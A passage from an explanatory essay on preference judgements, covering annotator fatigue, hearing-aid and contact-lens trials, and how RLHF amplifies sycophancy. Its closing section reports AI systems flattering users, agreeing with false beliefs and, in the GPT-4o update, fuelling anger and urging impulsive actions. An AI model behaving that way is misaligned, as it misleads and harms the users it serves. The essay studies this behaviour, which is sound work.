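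Extra answers average out noise only if they are good enough. Suppose again that a fresh listener picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, so the majority of five answers is right 94.2% of the time. The audiologist then asks about the same pair twice more, when the listener may be tired.

| Chance of picking the favourite in each of the last two answers | Chance that the majority of all seven is right |
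|---|---|
| 80% (still fresh) | 96.7% |
| 70% | 94.9% |
| 60% | 92.8% |
| 50% (guessing) | 90.4% |

With 60% accuracy, the extra questions make the result worse, even though each answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. The last two answers matter only if the first five split three to two. At 80% accuracy, such a split is four times as likely to favour the right setting as the wrong one, so there are four times as many good results to spoil as bad ones to rescue. If the late accuracy is *q*, the extra answers help on balance only when:

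q² / (1 − q)² > 4

So *q* must be above two-thirds. The limit is the same for any odd number of fresh answers. The two extra questions do harm once the listener's retest agreement falls from 68% to below about 56%.

If the tired listener could keep up 60% accuracy, it would take about 30 more answers for the majority to be as reliable as it was after the five fresh ones, and further answers would make it more reliable. But few clinics have time for 30 more questions, and the listener would probably not stay at 60%.

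Giving tired answers less weight keeps them from making the result less reliable. The ideal weight for an answer is the logarithm of its odds of being right. If fresh answers are right 80% of the time and tired ones 60%, one fresh answer counts as much as about 3.4 tired ones. Two tired answers could then never overturn a three-to-two result from fresh ones, so asking for them would waste time but do no harm. But to set the weights, the audiologist has to know how tired the listener is. It is simpler to ask the most important questions first and leave the rest for another day.

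If the new setting always comes second, boredom can distort the results more than readers would expect from the table's last row, because a listener who answers "two" out of habit chooses the new setting every time.

### How long annotators work

Annotators can face thousands of questions. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students each made 3,600 judgements in about six hours, one every six seconds. They checked AI answers against known correct ones and agreed closely with one another. Preference judgements take longer. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, just reading two of the 136-word answers in De Langis and colleagues' experiment would take more than a minute.

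Some annotators do much more than choose between replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of contractors review ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. For each task, a contractor reads a real user's request, summarises what the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of possible replies.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare record of agreement over time. Three students labelled more than 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral and so on. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two of the students also gave the same label in longer and longer runs, which may be a sign of boredom.

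Fatigue is only one possible explanation for the fall in agreement. The later batches coincided with tests and the end of term, and the students spread their work over more days. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. They couldn't see one another's labels, but those working at the same time may have been sitting together and discussing the hard cases. If so, discussion inflated the early agreement, and part of the later fall came from students discussing less.

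Speed was a poor guide to fatigue. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the biggest drop came while agreement was still high. *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions* likewise found that the time people spent on a choice depended on its difficulty and showed no trend over the session. A developer who flags fast annotators may therefore flag practised ones as well as careless ones.

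Few outsiders can repeat this analysis on preference data, because the available datasets often include timestamps but usually lack workload, breaks and time on task (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that strain could push many annotators' choices in the same direction, so that adding more annotators wouldn't cancel out the bias. For example, if people near the end of a shift favour answers that are quicker to read, a reward model will learn to favour those answers too. This is still a hypothesis, and the paper proposes tests for it.

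### Letting a chatbot answer

Annotators who tire of the work can also hand it to an AI model. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), contractors said that colleagues had lost their jobs for this. One who had used AI said they needed "a little boost" and found no joy in the work. Another, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. These accounts don't show how often this happens.

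The best measurement suggests that participants rarely use AI to help with their answers, at least in online research. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with their work on Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for studies. About 68% had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The rate didn't detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026. People were more likely to use ChatGPT in longer tasks, which would fit boredom, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the use.

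The true rate could be higher, because most of these people also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for signs such as pasted text in surveys of 250 people, and suspected AI use by fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific but more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Lengthening the survey from five minutes to ten made much less difference than the platform did. In Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues' *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online had noticed AI-written ones, though the share of answers written by AI could still be low. None of these figures covers contractors who rate chatbot replies all day and may have more reason to look for a shortcut.

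Openly showing annotators AI suggestions doesn't seem to save them much effort. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's.

The usual signs of fatigue won't reveal that an annotator is using a chatbot. Chatbots don't tire, so an annotator who starts using one may even seem to become more consistent. Writing style can reveal a chatbot's use in written answers, but a paired comparison records only a click. About half of the chatbot-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check. Researchers approved 99.6% of all assisted submissions for payment, about the same share as for unassisted ones.

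## Whether the clinic's choice still wins in daily life

A rested, honest and consistent patient can still choose the wrong setting, because they judge it in the clinic on a few sentences or a row of letters and then wear the device in restaurants, in traffic and in front of the television. A field trial, in which people use both options in daily life, can show whether they still prefer the one they chose in the clinic.

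### Two settings worn for two weeks

In *Predicting individual hearing-aid preference in the field using laboratory paired comparisons*, Dahlquist, Larsson and colleagues (2015) had 20 experienced hearing-aid wearers compare two settings at home and in a laboratory. One was the prescription of the manufacturer Widex, where the researchers worked. The other gave less gain in a broad region around 1 kHz. Neither the participants nor the testers knew which was which. Tasnim and colleagues' earlier example of clarity against comfort comes from the laboratory half of this study.

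For two weeks, participants switched between the settings in situations they chose and noted in a diary which they preferred. They made a median of 27 entries each and wore the aids for about 11 hours a day. At the end they named an overall favourite in an interview and filled in a questionnaire about ten situations, such as resting on a train. In the laboratory they said which setting they preferred for speech, music, birdsong and a football chant. For some of these sounds they also judged clarity, comfort or loudness, making 16 measures in total.

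At the group level, the laboratory and field results agreed. In the laboratory, listeners found speech clearer with more gain and the sound more comfortable with less. The diaries and questionnaires showed a similar tendency to prefer more gain for conversation and attentive listening, and less for background sounds. The field differences were small, though, and only one of the ten questionnaire situations, the train, gave a statistically significant result. In the interview, nine people chose the setting with more gain and eleven the one with less.

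For individuals, the laboratory test failed. None of its 16 measures correlated with the person's choice in the interview.

A laboratory test can correctly predict how many people will prefer a setting at home without predicting which people will. Suppose 10 of 20 people choose setting A in the laboratory and 10 choose it at home. The totals match even if only half of the people made the same choice both times, which is what you'd expect if they had tossed coins. A manufacturer deciding which setting to ship could still use the laboratory result, but an audiologist fitting one patient could not.

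Dahlquist and colleagues doubt that the settings were too similar, because participants heard the difference easily and often called it at least moderate. They suggest other reasons. Participants only listened in the laboratory, whereas at home they also talked and heard their own voices. They could turn down a setting that was too loud at home, but not in the laboratory. They may also have focused on a small detail of a recording. The test sounds may not have matched their daily lives, although laboratory choices predicted home choices no better when the researchers analysed only the most familiar kinds of sound.

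The laboratory answers were also unreliable for speech. When participants judged their preference a second time, only their answers for music agreed acceptably with the first ones. Between the two rounds, they had judged clarity and comfort separately and learned that "better" could mean either. The question had seemed easy before, but some now asked, "Do you want me to concentrate on speech intelligibility or comfort?"

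Unreliable answers limit how well any test can predict. The observed correlation between two measures is roughly:

observed = true × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Here a measure's reliability is the correlation between two repetitions of it. If reliability is 0.2 for the laboratory test and 0.8 for the interview, the two measures will correlate at only 0.40, even if the preferences behind them are identical. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a study that size could easily miss a real relationship. But noise is unlikely to explain everything, because the music comparisons were more reliable and didn't predict the final choice either.

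The field measures mostly agreed. The interview answer correlated with the diary in six of seven kinds of situation. This agreement may be inflated, because each setting kept the same program number throughout the trial. Someone who decided in the first few days that program 2 was better could keep writing "2" out of habit.

### Testing during a conversation

Researchers from the same laboratory then developed a test that includes real conversation. *LEAP, a new laboratory test for evaluating auditory preference* (Smeds, Dahlquist and colleagues, 2019) compares it with a field trial of ten experienced wearers. The wearers tried two settings that differed by 6 to 8 dB between 1 and 2 kHz. For two weeks, a phone prompted them every 90 minutes to compare the settings and describe what they were doing. They sent 1,044 reports, 64% of which included a comparison.

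The participants then came to an ordinary office, where they chatted with a tester in quiet and in canteen noise, joined a three-way conversation, watched television, and vacuumed small pieces of macaroni off the floor. In each situation they switched between the settings and said which they preferred. The researchers added an average of two situations from each person's own reports. Two rounds took 56 minutes on average, and participants gave the same answer in both rounds 80% of the time. One round of the five basic situations takes about 20 minutes, which a clinic might manage.

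Eight of the ten people had the same overall favourite in the test as in the field. This is encouraging, but when asked which setting they would keep, eight people chose the one with more gain, so a test that recommended more gain to everybody would also have been right for eight. Two unrelated tests would agree for about seven people in ten by chance if eight in ten favoured the same setting in each (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

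The order of the study also helped the two results agree. The field trial came first, and the settings kept their program numbers in the laboratory, so participants could remember which number they had liked at home and choose it again. Smeds and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend shuffling the numbers in future. They also note that they have yet to show that the test can predict a field result in advance.

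The phone reports show how much the mix of situations matters. Only 30% came from conversations and 23% from attentive listening, such as watching television. Almost half came when the person was listening to nothing in particular. Suppose someone prefers more gain for conversation and attentive listening, and less the rest of the time. They would choose more gain in four of the test's five basic situations but in only 53% of their daily life, so the test would show a strong preference in someone who is almost evenly divided.

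More background listening is hard to add to the test because people start to listen attentively as soon as a tester asks them to compare two settings. The macaroni was a way around this, since it gave participants a reason to notice sounds around them without concentrating on speech.

### A recommendation that most people followed

*Sound Preference Predicts Real-Life Hearing Aid Preference* (Lelic, Marmel and Balling, 2026) reports the most successful prediction of real-life preference. Seventeen people, 12 of them new to hearing aids, listened to two sound profiles in five scenes: driving, a park, a kitchen, a noisy restaurant and a piano piece. One profile emphasized the main sound, while the other aimed for a more natural balance between that sound and its background. Participants could switch between the two for as long as they liked and could answer "no preference".

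They then took home two pairs of hearing aids, one for each kind of sound, and wore them on alternate days for two weeks. Fifteen of the 17 (88%) wanted to buy the pair that matched their choice in the clinic. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 98%, but it is very unlikely to be 50%.

Before the trial, however, the clinician told participants which pair matched their preference. In the experiment with identical "new" and "conventional" aids, the label alone led everyone with a preference to choose the "new" one. A recommendation based on a person's own answers may be at least as persuasive. Lelic and colleagues, who work for the group that developed the tool, acknowledge the possible bias but reply that clinicians will disclose the result in practice, so the trial measured the tool as people will use it. That is a fair reply if the aim is to help patients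 settle on an aid, but the trial doesn't show that the listening test identified the aid they would have chosen on their own. Testing that would require keeping the recommendation secret until the end.

The trial also left out everyone for whom the tool found no preference, whose choices are the hardest to predict. In a separate evaluation, the tool found a moderate or strong preference in only about 40% of patients. If its recommendation were right for 88% of them and, by chance, for half of the rest, it would be right for about 65% of patients overall. A clinic could still use the tool well by making recommendations only to people with a clear preference and letting the others choose by price or comfort in the ear.

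Of the two people who went against the recommendation, one chose a brand they had worn before. Familiarity may sometimes outweigh a preference formed in a short comparison, though one person is not much evidence.

### Predicting the choice from reports during the day

If a few minutes in a clinic are a poor sample of someone's daily life, many short reports from that life should predict their preference better. Christensen, Rumley and colleagues tested this with 40 experienced wearers in *Predicting Individual Hearing-Aid Preference From Self-Reported Listening Experiences in Daily Life* (2024). Each person wore two hearing-aid models for two weeks each, in random order. The models differed mainly in noise reduction. Participants rated their hearing repeatedly during the day and filled in a standard 49-item questionnaire.

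The researchers averaged each person's ratings for each model and predicted that the person would prefer the one with the higher average. This was right for 72.5% of people with the daily ratings and 71.8% with the questionnaire, even though each person had spent two weeks with each model. A half-hour clinic test that predicted preferences as accurately would therefore be a good one.

A machine-learning model did much better, classifying 93.8% of individual reports correctly when it also had information about the surrounding sound. Surprisingly, a single report predicted better than the average of all of them. Context may explain some of the improvement, since a rating of "good" means more in a noisy restaurant than in a quiet kitchen. But if reports from the same person appeared in both the training and test data, the model could also have learned to identify people by their surroundings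 and reproduce their earlier preferences, in which case it would do worse with a new patient.

In another field trial, however, participants' ratings during the trial didn't correlate with the program they finally chose. *Learning hearing aid preferences from key complex listening situations in everyday life* (Pontoppidan, Sørensen and colleagues, 2023) reports on 29 experienced wearers who had four programs for four to six weeks: a default, one with 4 to 6 dB more treble, one with noise reduction that started in easier situations, and one with both changes. They rated their hearing about every two hours. At the end, 38% chose the default, 28% the program with both changes, and 17% each of the programs with a single change.

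The ratings mostly reflected how difficult the situation was, and they were higher in easy places whatever the program. The sound levels recorded by the hearing aids were more informative. People who chose only the extra noise reduction had spent their time in the loudest and noisiest surroundings, while those who chose only the extra treble had been in quieter ones. Pontoppidan and colleagues suspect that too few reports came from times when the programs really differed. Noise reduction that starts earlier makes no difference in a silent room, so only a few of several hundred ratings may be useful. *Reasons for ceiling ratings in real-life evaluations of hearing aids* cites a few studies in which daily reports did show a benefit, but the hearing aids in those studies differed a lot.

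### Contact lenses after the fitting visit

Fitting a multifocal contact lens depends more on the patient's opinion than prescribing ordinary glasses does. From about the age of 40, people gradually lose the ability to focus on near objects. A multifocal contact lens compensates by placing both distance and near power in front of the pupil, so a blurred image always overlaps the sharp one. Patients have to decide whether they can tolerate the blur.

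Many people change their minds about their lenses within days. Sutton (2017), in *Satisfaction with multifocals at fitting, after trial, linked*, reports a study by Diec and colleagues in which 55 people wore one brand of multifocals for about a week, and 46 of them then tried a second. At the fitting visit, 65% were willing to buy the lenses, but only 41% were at the final visit, at least five days later. Satisfaction with vision and comfort had also fallen, and people saw less clearly at near and middle distances than they had first thought. Their ratings in questionnaires at home on days 2 and 4 were much the same as at the final visit, so most of the disappointment seems to have come early.

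First impressions still help predict success with a lens. *Multifocal contact lens success predictability* (Lazon de la Jara, Sulley and colleagues, 2024) combined three studies in which 210 people each wore two kinds of multifocal lens for a week. Of 14 possible predictors, the best was people's satisfaction with their vision when they first received the lenses, rated from 0 to 100.

| First rating of vision | Result after one week |
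|---|---|
| Above 91 | 70.8% were satisfied with their vision |
| 80 or below | 73.4% were dissatisfied |
| Above 94 | 74.6% intended to buy |
| 63 or below | 65.9% did not intend to buy |

The two findings are compatible, because if everyone's satisfaction fell by 15 points in the first week, the people who started highest would still finish highest, even though every first rating had been too high. An optometrist can therefore use the first reaction to decide who should try another lens, but not to predict how satisfied the patient will be. The table probably makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because a statistical program chose the cut-off scores to separate these same people as well as possible. The optometrist also learns little from a first rating of 85, which falls between the cut-offs.

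A week is also a short trial. *Randomised controlled trial of HOYA one-day multifocal contact lenses* (Evans, Yammouni and colleagues, 2024) cites success rates of 67% to 83% when people first receive multifocal lenses, but only 30% to 40% among long-term wearers. In the paper's own trial, 60 people wore two brands for two weeks each. They showed no significant overall preference, although one brand was better for near vision and the other for distance. As with the hearing aids, some people clearly did better with one or the other, despite the even result for the group.

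### What the letter chart misses

Optometrists can check a patient's opinion against the letter chart, but the chart is a poor predictor of satisfaction with multifocal lenses. In 2009, Papas and colleagues followed wearers through their first days with the lenses. Papas reports in *Presbyopic Lens Performance and the "Real World"* that the wearers' satisfaction changed significantly without any matching change in how well they read letters at distance or near.

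In the same year, Woods and colleagues had people rate their vision from 0 to 100 on a phone during everyday tasks outside the clinic. Participants drove to a coffee shop after dark, read the menu and a newspaper, walked a set route looking for information, and watched television at home. Papas reports that letter chart scores predicted these ratings poorly. On most tasks, participants rated their vision higher with multifocal lenses than with monovision, in which one eye has a lens for distance and the other a lens for near. However, the researchers had not adjusted the near power for each person, which may have put monovision at a disadvantage.

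In *Investigating the utility of clinical assessments to predict success*, Sivardeen, Laughton and Wolffsohn had 35 people wear monovision lenses and four brands of multifocals for four weeks each, without knowing which they had. Twelve people preferred the same multifocal, ten preferred monovision, and the rest were divided among the other three multifocals. The researchers found little connection between these choices and people's hobbies, personality, pupil size, optical defects, reading speed or sensitivity to glare.

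There were a few exceptions. For example, people who favoured the most popular multifocal had read high-contrast letters better with it than with the other lenses. With so many tests, a few such results would turn up by chance. But the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Participants also had to name a favourite, so those who liked two lenses equally were guessing, and no test could have predicted their choices.

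### Glasses that patients bring back

Ordinary glasses succeed far more often. Beesley, Davey and Elliott (2022), in *What are the causes of non‐tolerance to new spectacles*, studied patients at a large British chain who complained about new glasses and came back for another examination. These rechecks followed 2.3% of eye examinations and 3.9% of glasses sales. The true share of unhappy patients must be higher, because some stop wearing their new glasses and never return.

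Two experienced optometrists reviewed 279 cases and judged what had gone wrong.

| Judged cause | Share of rechecks |
|---|---|
| Error in measuring the prescription | 71.7% |
| Patient did not adapt to an accurate prescription | 15.1% |
| Type of lens | 5.7% |
| Disease | 5.0% |
| Data entry mistake | 2.5% |

The first row may overstate the optometrists' share of the blame. In 86% of the cases involving the prescription, the new prescription was within 0.50 D of the rejected one, and two competent optometrists can easily differ by that much on the same eye. Some patients may have received a second reading within this normal variation and preferred it. A sympathetic second examination may also have helped. Beesley and colleagues considered 40% of the prescription rechecks unsatisfactory, yet when the practice telephoned, 29 of the patients who had received one said they were happy.

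Earlier studies found a different breakdown of causes. *Systematic Review of Myopia Progression after Cessation of Optical Interventions* cites figures that attribute 47.4% of rejections to incorrect refraction or trouble with bifocal and multifocal glasses, and 16.3% to poor communication, especially between doctors and patients who spoke different languages.

The direction of the errors is easier to interpret. Too much plus or too little minus contributed to 26% of the problems, against 11% for the opposite error. The imbalance was even larger among people over 60 who complained of blurred distance vision. Too much plus or too little minus caused 31 of these 67 cases, and the opposite error caused three. Young eyes can compensate for too much minus by focusing, but not for too much plus, which could skew the complaints. But people over 60 have almost no focusing power left, so this probably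 doesn't fully explain the imbalance.

Beesley and colleagues conclude that optometrists apply the rule of maximum plus too readily. The rule guards against extra minus, but it can leave patients with slightly blurred distance vision, especially if the examiner forgets to correct for a short room.

About a third of the patients who came back had reported no problem with their old glasses. Beesley and colleagues argue that the optometrists could have prevented these complaints by following the maxim "if it ain't broke, don't fix it", or at least by changing the prescription only part of the way. Of the patients the practice later reached, 31 had gone back to their old prescription, or most of the way to it, at the recheck, and 30 of those were happy.

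The maxim is probably good advice. An optometrist who left the prescriptions of patients without symptoms unchanged would avoid some complaints but also miss some improvements. The study can't show how many improvements, because it included only people who complained. Other patients without symptoms must also have received a new prescription, and some of them may have been delighted that they could read road signs from further away.

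Small differences between prescriptions don't trouble most people. *Quality of eyeglass prescriptions from a low-cost wavefront autorefractor* reports the blind comparison in rural India, in which the 708 participants only marginally favoured one source of prescription over the other. The 438 participants aged 40 or younger showed no significant preference between a prescription based on their answers and one from the machine.

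### Preferences that change with use

Vision and satisfaction can both change as people get used to a lens, and they don't always change in the same direction.

| Device and measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Multifocal contact lenses: willing to buy | Fitting to at least day 5 | Fell from 65% to 41% |
| Multifocal contact lenses: distance vision in the weaker-preference eye | Day 1 to day 15 | Improved by one line on the chart |
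| Monovision contact lenses: the same measure | Day 1 to day 15 | No such improvement |
| Progressive glasses, standard design: satisfaction | Day 10 to day 30 | Rose from 6.56 to 6.91 |
| Progressive glasses, customised design: satisfaction | Day 10 to day 30 | Rose from 6.37 to 7.06 |

The second and third rows come from *Adaptation to multifocal and monovision contact lens correction* (Fernandes, Neves and colleagues, 2013). The "weaker-preference eye" is the eye the brain relies on less, which optometrists call the non-dominant eye. Near vision in the dominant eye also improved with the multifocals. So people can read more letters after two weeks with a lens, while others given the same type of lens have already decided not to buy it.

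The last two rows are from *Visual satisfaction with progressive addition lenses*. Progressive glasses change power gradually from top to bottom, and wearers have to learn where to look. Satisfaction rose with both designs, about twice as much with the customised one, but people didn't rate either design significantly higher than the other at either time. The increase was clearest among first-time wearers with the customised design, which would fit with their learning a skill.

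People tend to judge multifocal contact lenses too favorably after a five-minute trial, and they can judge progressive glasses too harshly if asked in the second week. Evans and colleagues cite a review suggesting that people may need two weeks to adapt to multifocal contact lenses. In Beesley and colleagues' study, half of the patients who complained about new glasses did so within a week. Some of them might have been content if they had waited, although the reviewers thought this was true of only a minority.

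Much less is known about hearing aids, because most of these trials gave people only two weeks with each setting or with both together. The wearers who moved from low-gain aids to a much higher prescription may have adapted to it, but the starting point could also explain the setting they settled on. Lelic and colleagues acknowledge that preferences could have changed after their trial ended.

### Preferring one setting and hearing better with another

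A field trial shows which setting people like after using it, but that is not always the setting that helps them most. Dahlquist and colleagues think their laboratory listeners preferred less gain in cafeteria noise because comfort mattered more to them there than clarity. However, the listeners gave only their opinions about clarity, and the study did not measure how many words they understood.

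Other experiments did measure understanding, and found that people may prefer something that doesn't improve it, or not prefer something that does. Smeds and colleagues note that people may like noise reduction for its comfort even though it doesn't help them understand more. Listeners in Jorgensen and colleagues' study preferred having more settings to choose from, although speech tests detected no difference. In the test of the eardrum hearing aid, the full range of pitches made plural endings much easier to hear, but only two of 15 people chose it both times.

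Preferring the less helpful setting can be reasonable. Suppose someone divides their day as Smeds and colleagues' participants did, with 30% conversation, 23% attentive listening and 47% everything else. Suppose also that more gain is worth 2 points to them in conversation and 1 point in attentive listening, while less gain is worth 2 points the rest of the time. Weighted by time, more gain scores 0.83 and less gain 0.94, so the person prefers less gain overall. If an hour of conversation matters twice as much to them as an hour of anything else, they prefer more gain, by 1.43 to 0.94. A diary that counts every entry equally would not reflect that difference in importance.

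Audiologists don't agree on which result should count most. In *Is the outcome of fitting hearing aids to adults affected*, Almufarrij, Dillon and Munro (2021) planned a review of whether people do better with gain based on their own audiogram than with gain set some other way, including by the wearers themselves. They made listening preference the main outcome and speech understanding a secondary one. The guidelines for severe hearing loss, by contrast, allow adjustments to the patient's taste only if speech stays audible.

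The lenses a patient prefers can make driving less safe. Papas describes an experiment in which people drove at night on a closed road. Compared with drivers in glasses, those with monovision had to get about 10 metres closer to a sign before they could read it, and those with multifocal contact lenses about 20 metres closer. At 60 km/h, 20 metres is a little over a second of warning. Yet multifocals had scored higher than monovision on most of Woods and colleagues' satisfaction ratings. The drivers with contact lenses did slow down, and they were new to the lenses, so experienced wearers might do better. But a driver who has never compared the distances has no way of noticing that they are reading signs later.

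Monovision also weakens depth perception, a drawback that is easy to miss. In a laboratory study, people wearing it walked more slowly and their toes cleared a step by less. Ten of Sivardeen and colleagues' 35 participants still preferred it, although as a group they saw less clearly with it across a range of distances than the people who had rejected it.

### Telling the causes apart

A clinic's choice can fail at home for four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

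| Cause | How a researcher could recognise it |
|---|---|
| Noise in the answers | Repeating the clinic test brings its result closer to the choice at home |
| Unrepresentative test situations | Testing the situations each person meets most often brings the results closer |
| Adaptation | The same clinic test gives a different result after weeks of use |
| A preference for something other than benefit | Clinic and home agree, but a speech or driving test favours the other option |

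Noise alone can cause much disagreement. If a clinic test identifies someone's real favourite 80% of the time and their final choice matches it 90% of the time, the two will agree only 74% of the time. Taking the majority of five clinic answers would raise this to about 85%. Noise probably explains much of Dahlquist and colleagues' result, because the speech comparisons gave inconsistent answers when repeated.

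The evidence about test situations is mixed. Preferences clearly depend on what people are listening to, and the noise-reduction choices in Pontoppidan and colleagues' trial varied with the noise in people's daily lives. But Dahlquist and colleagues gained nothing by concentrating on familiar sounds. In *Preferred hearing aid frequency responses in simulated listening* (1994), four listeners chose much the same balance of pitches in five simulated places, from a quiet room to an echoing lecture hall with noise. Four listeners are too few to settle the matter, but more realistic sounds may not be enough if the person still has nothing to do except listen.

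Adaptation is the best-supported explanation for lenses but the least tested one for hearing aids. A stronger trial would give the clinic test twice before people take the devices home and again after several weeks, with the labels shuffled each time. If the two early results differ, the answers are noisy, and if they match but the later one differs, the person has probably adapted. Smeds and colleagues tested people only after their field trial, and Lelic and colleagues only before theirs, so neither could make this comparison.

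Better questions won't remove the fourth cause, because the patient is reporting their preference correctly. An audiologist can discover it only by measuring speech understanding with both settings. The patient may still reasonably choose the more comfortable setting, but they will know how many more words they miss with it.

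## Whether AI answers people approve of also help them

Someone who prefers a comfortable hearing-aid setting may miss some words, but an ordinary aid doesn't change in response to their approval, and a trainable one can adjust only a few controls, such as volume. Preference-based training can change anything a language model writes, including its claims about how good its own advice is. If raters prefer false reassurance to honest doubt, training will make false reassurance more common.

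One result is sycophancy, in which an AI system flatters or agrees with the user even when doing so makes its answer less accurate or harms the user's interests. A sycophantic model might accept a user's wrong answer to a quiz question, or tell someone who treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong.

### From a slight bias to a large change

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a slight bias among annotators can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Take a question in which the user has stated a false belief:

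1. Annotators compare an answer that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it. Suppose they pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, perhaps because it seems kinder or because they share the mistake.
2. By the Bradley-Terry equation, the reward model then scores the agreeing answer 0.2 points higher.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the idealised version, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability × exp(β × score).

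β describes how strongly training favours a higher score over keeping the model close to its original behaviour. The table assumes that the model agreed with the false belief 10% of the time before training and that every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points more than every correcting one.

| β | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 45% |
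| 20 | 86% |

The annotators' bias is the same in every row, but each extra unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 55/45, or about 1.22. Unlike random changes of mind, a bias that most annotators share doesn't average out, so training compounds it.

Hard training can increase agreement even when the reward model gives corrections higher scores on average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 3. If the model starts by agreeing 10% of the time, training with a β of 1 reduces this to about 7%, but a β of 2 raises it to 24%. At a β of 2, nearly all the agreeing answers are charming ones. A developer who tested only the model trained with a β of 1 would conclude that the reward model was working well.

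Shapira and colleagues also measured how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion, or had the user challenge the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

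The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and rarer on the rest. This is unsurprising, since the researchers had used similar scores to sort the questions, but the first group made up 30% to 40% of them, which is a large share. That share might be different for answers that a model writes without instructions to agree or disagree.

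The researchers suspect the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a misconception will favour an answer that shares it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, letting people choose for themselves, which works well for lenses, could make a chatbot more sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a roughly 24-hour rollback to the previous version.

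OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

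A small change in the weight given to the thumbs signal can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the honest answer leads by 0.05 points. At a weight of 0.7, the flattering answer leads by the same amount.

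OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
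| Hands-on trials by expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

Expert testers were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI released it because users in an A/B test liked it, a decision the company later called wrong. A larger test of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake, because it had partly trained the update to win the approval that the test measured. The expert testers gave a separate but vague opinion. Some were more worried about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

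In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. Its fuller account on 2 May concentrated on the release process. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, invite some users to try models early, and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

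Sycophancy hasn't disappeared since then. In May 2026, the software developer Willison quoted Anthropic's figures on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In both areas, AI developers have few facts to check the advice against.

### Advice after an argument

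Advice about an argument can please the person who asked for it while making things worse with the other person. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI model for eight rounds. Participants were randomly assigned a model that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it.

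People who talked to the affirming model felt 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

The effects on judgement were larger in experiments with imagined conflicts, where participants read a single reply. After an affirming reply, people felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, included one of these experiments. The published version adds another, in which 801 people were told that their reply came from either a person or an AI system, although AI had written all the replies. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI, but it influenced their judgement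 just as much.

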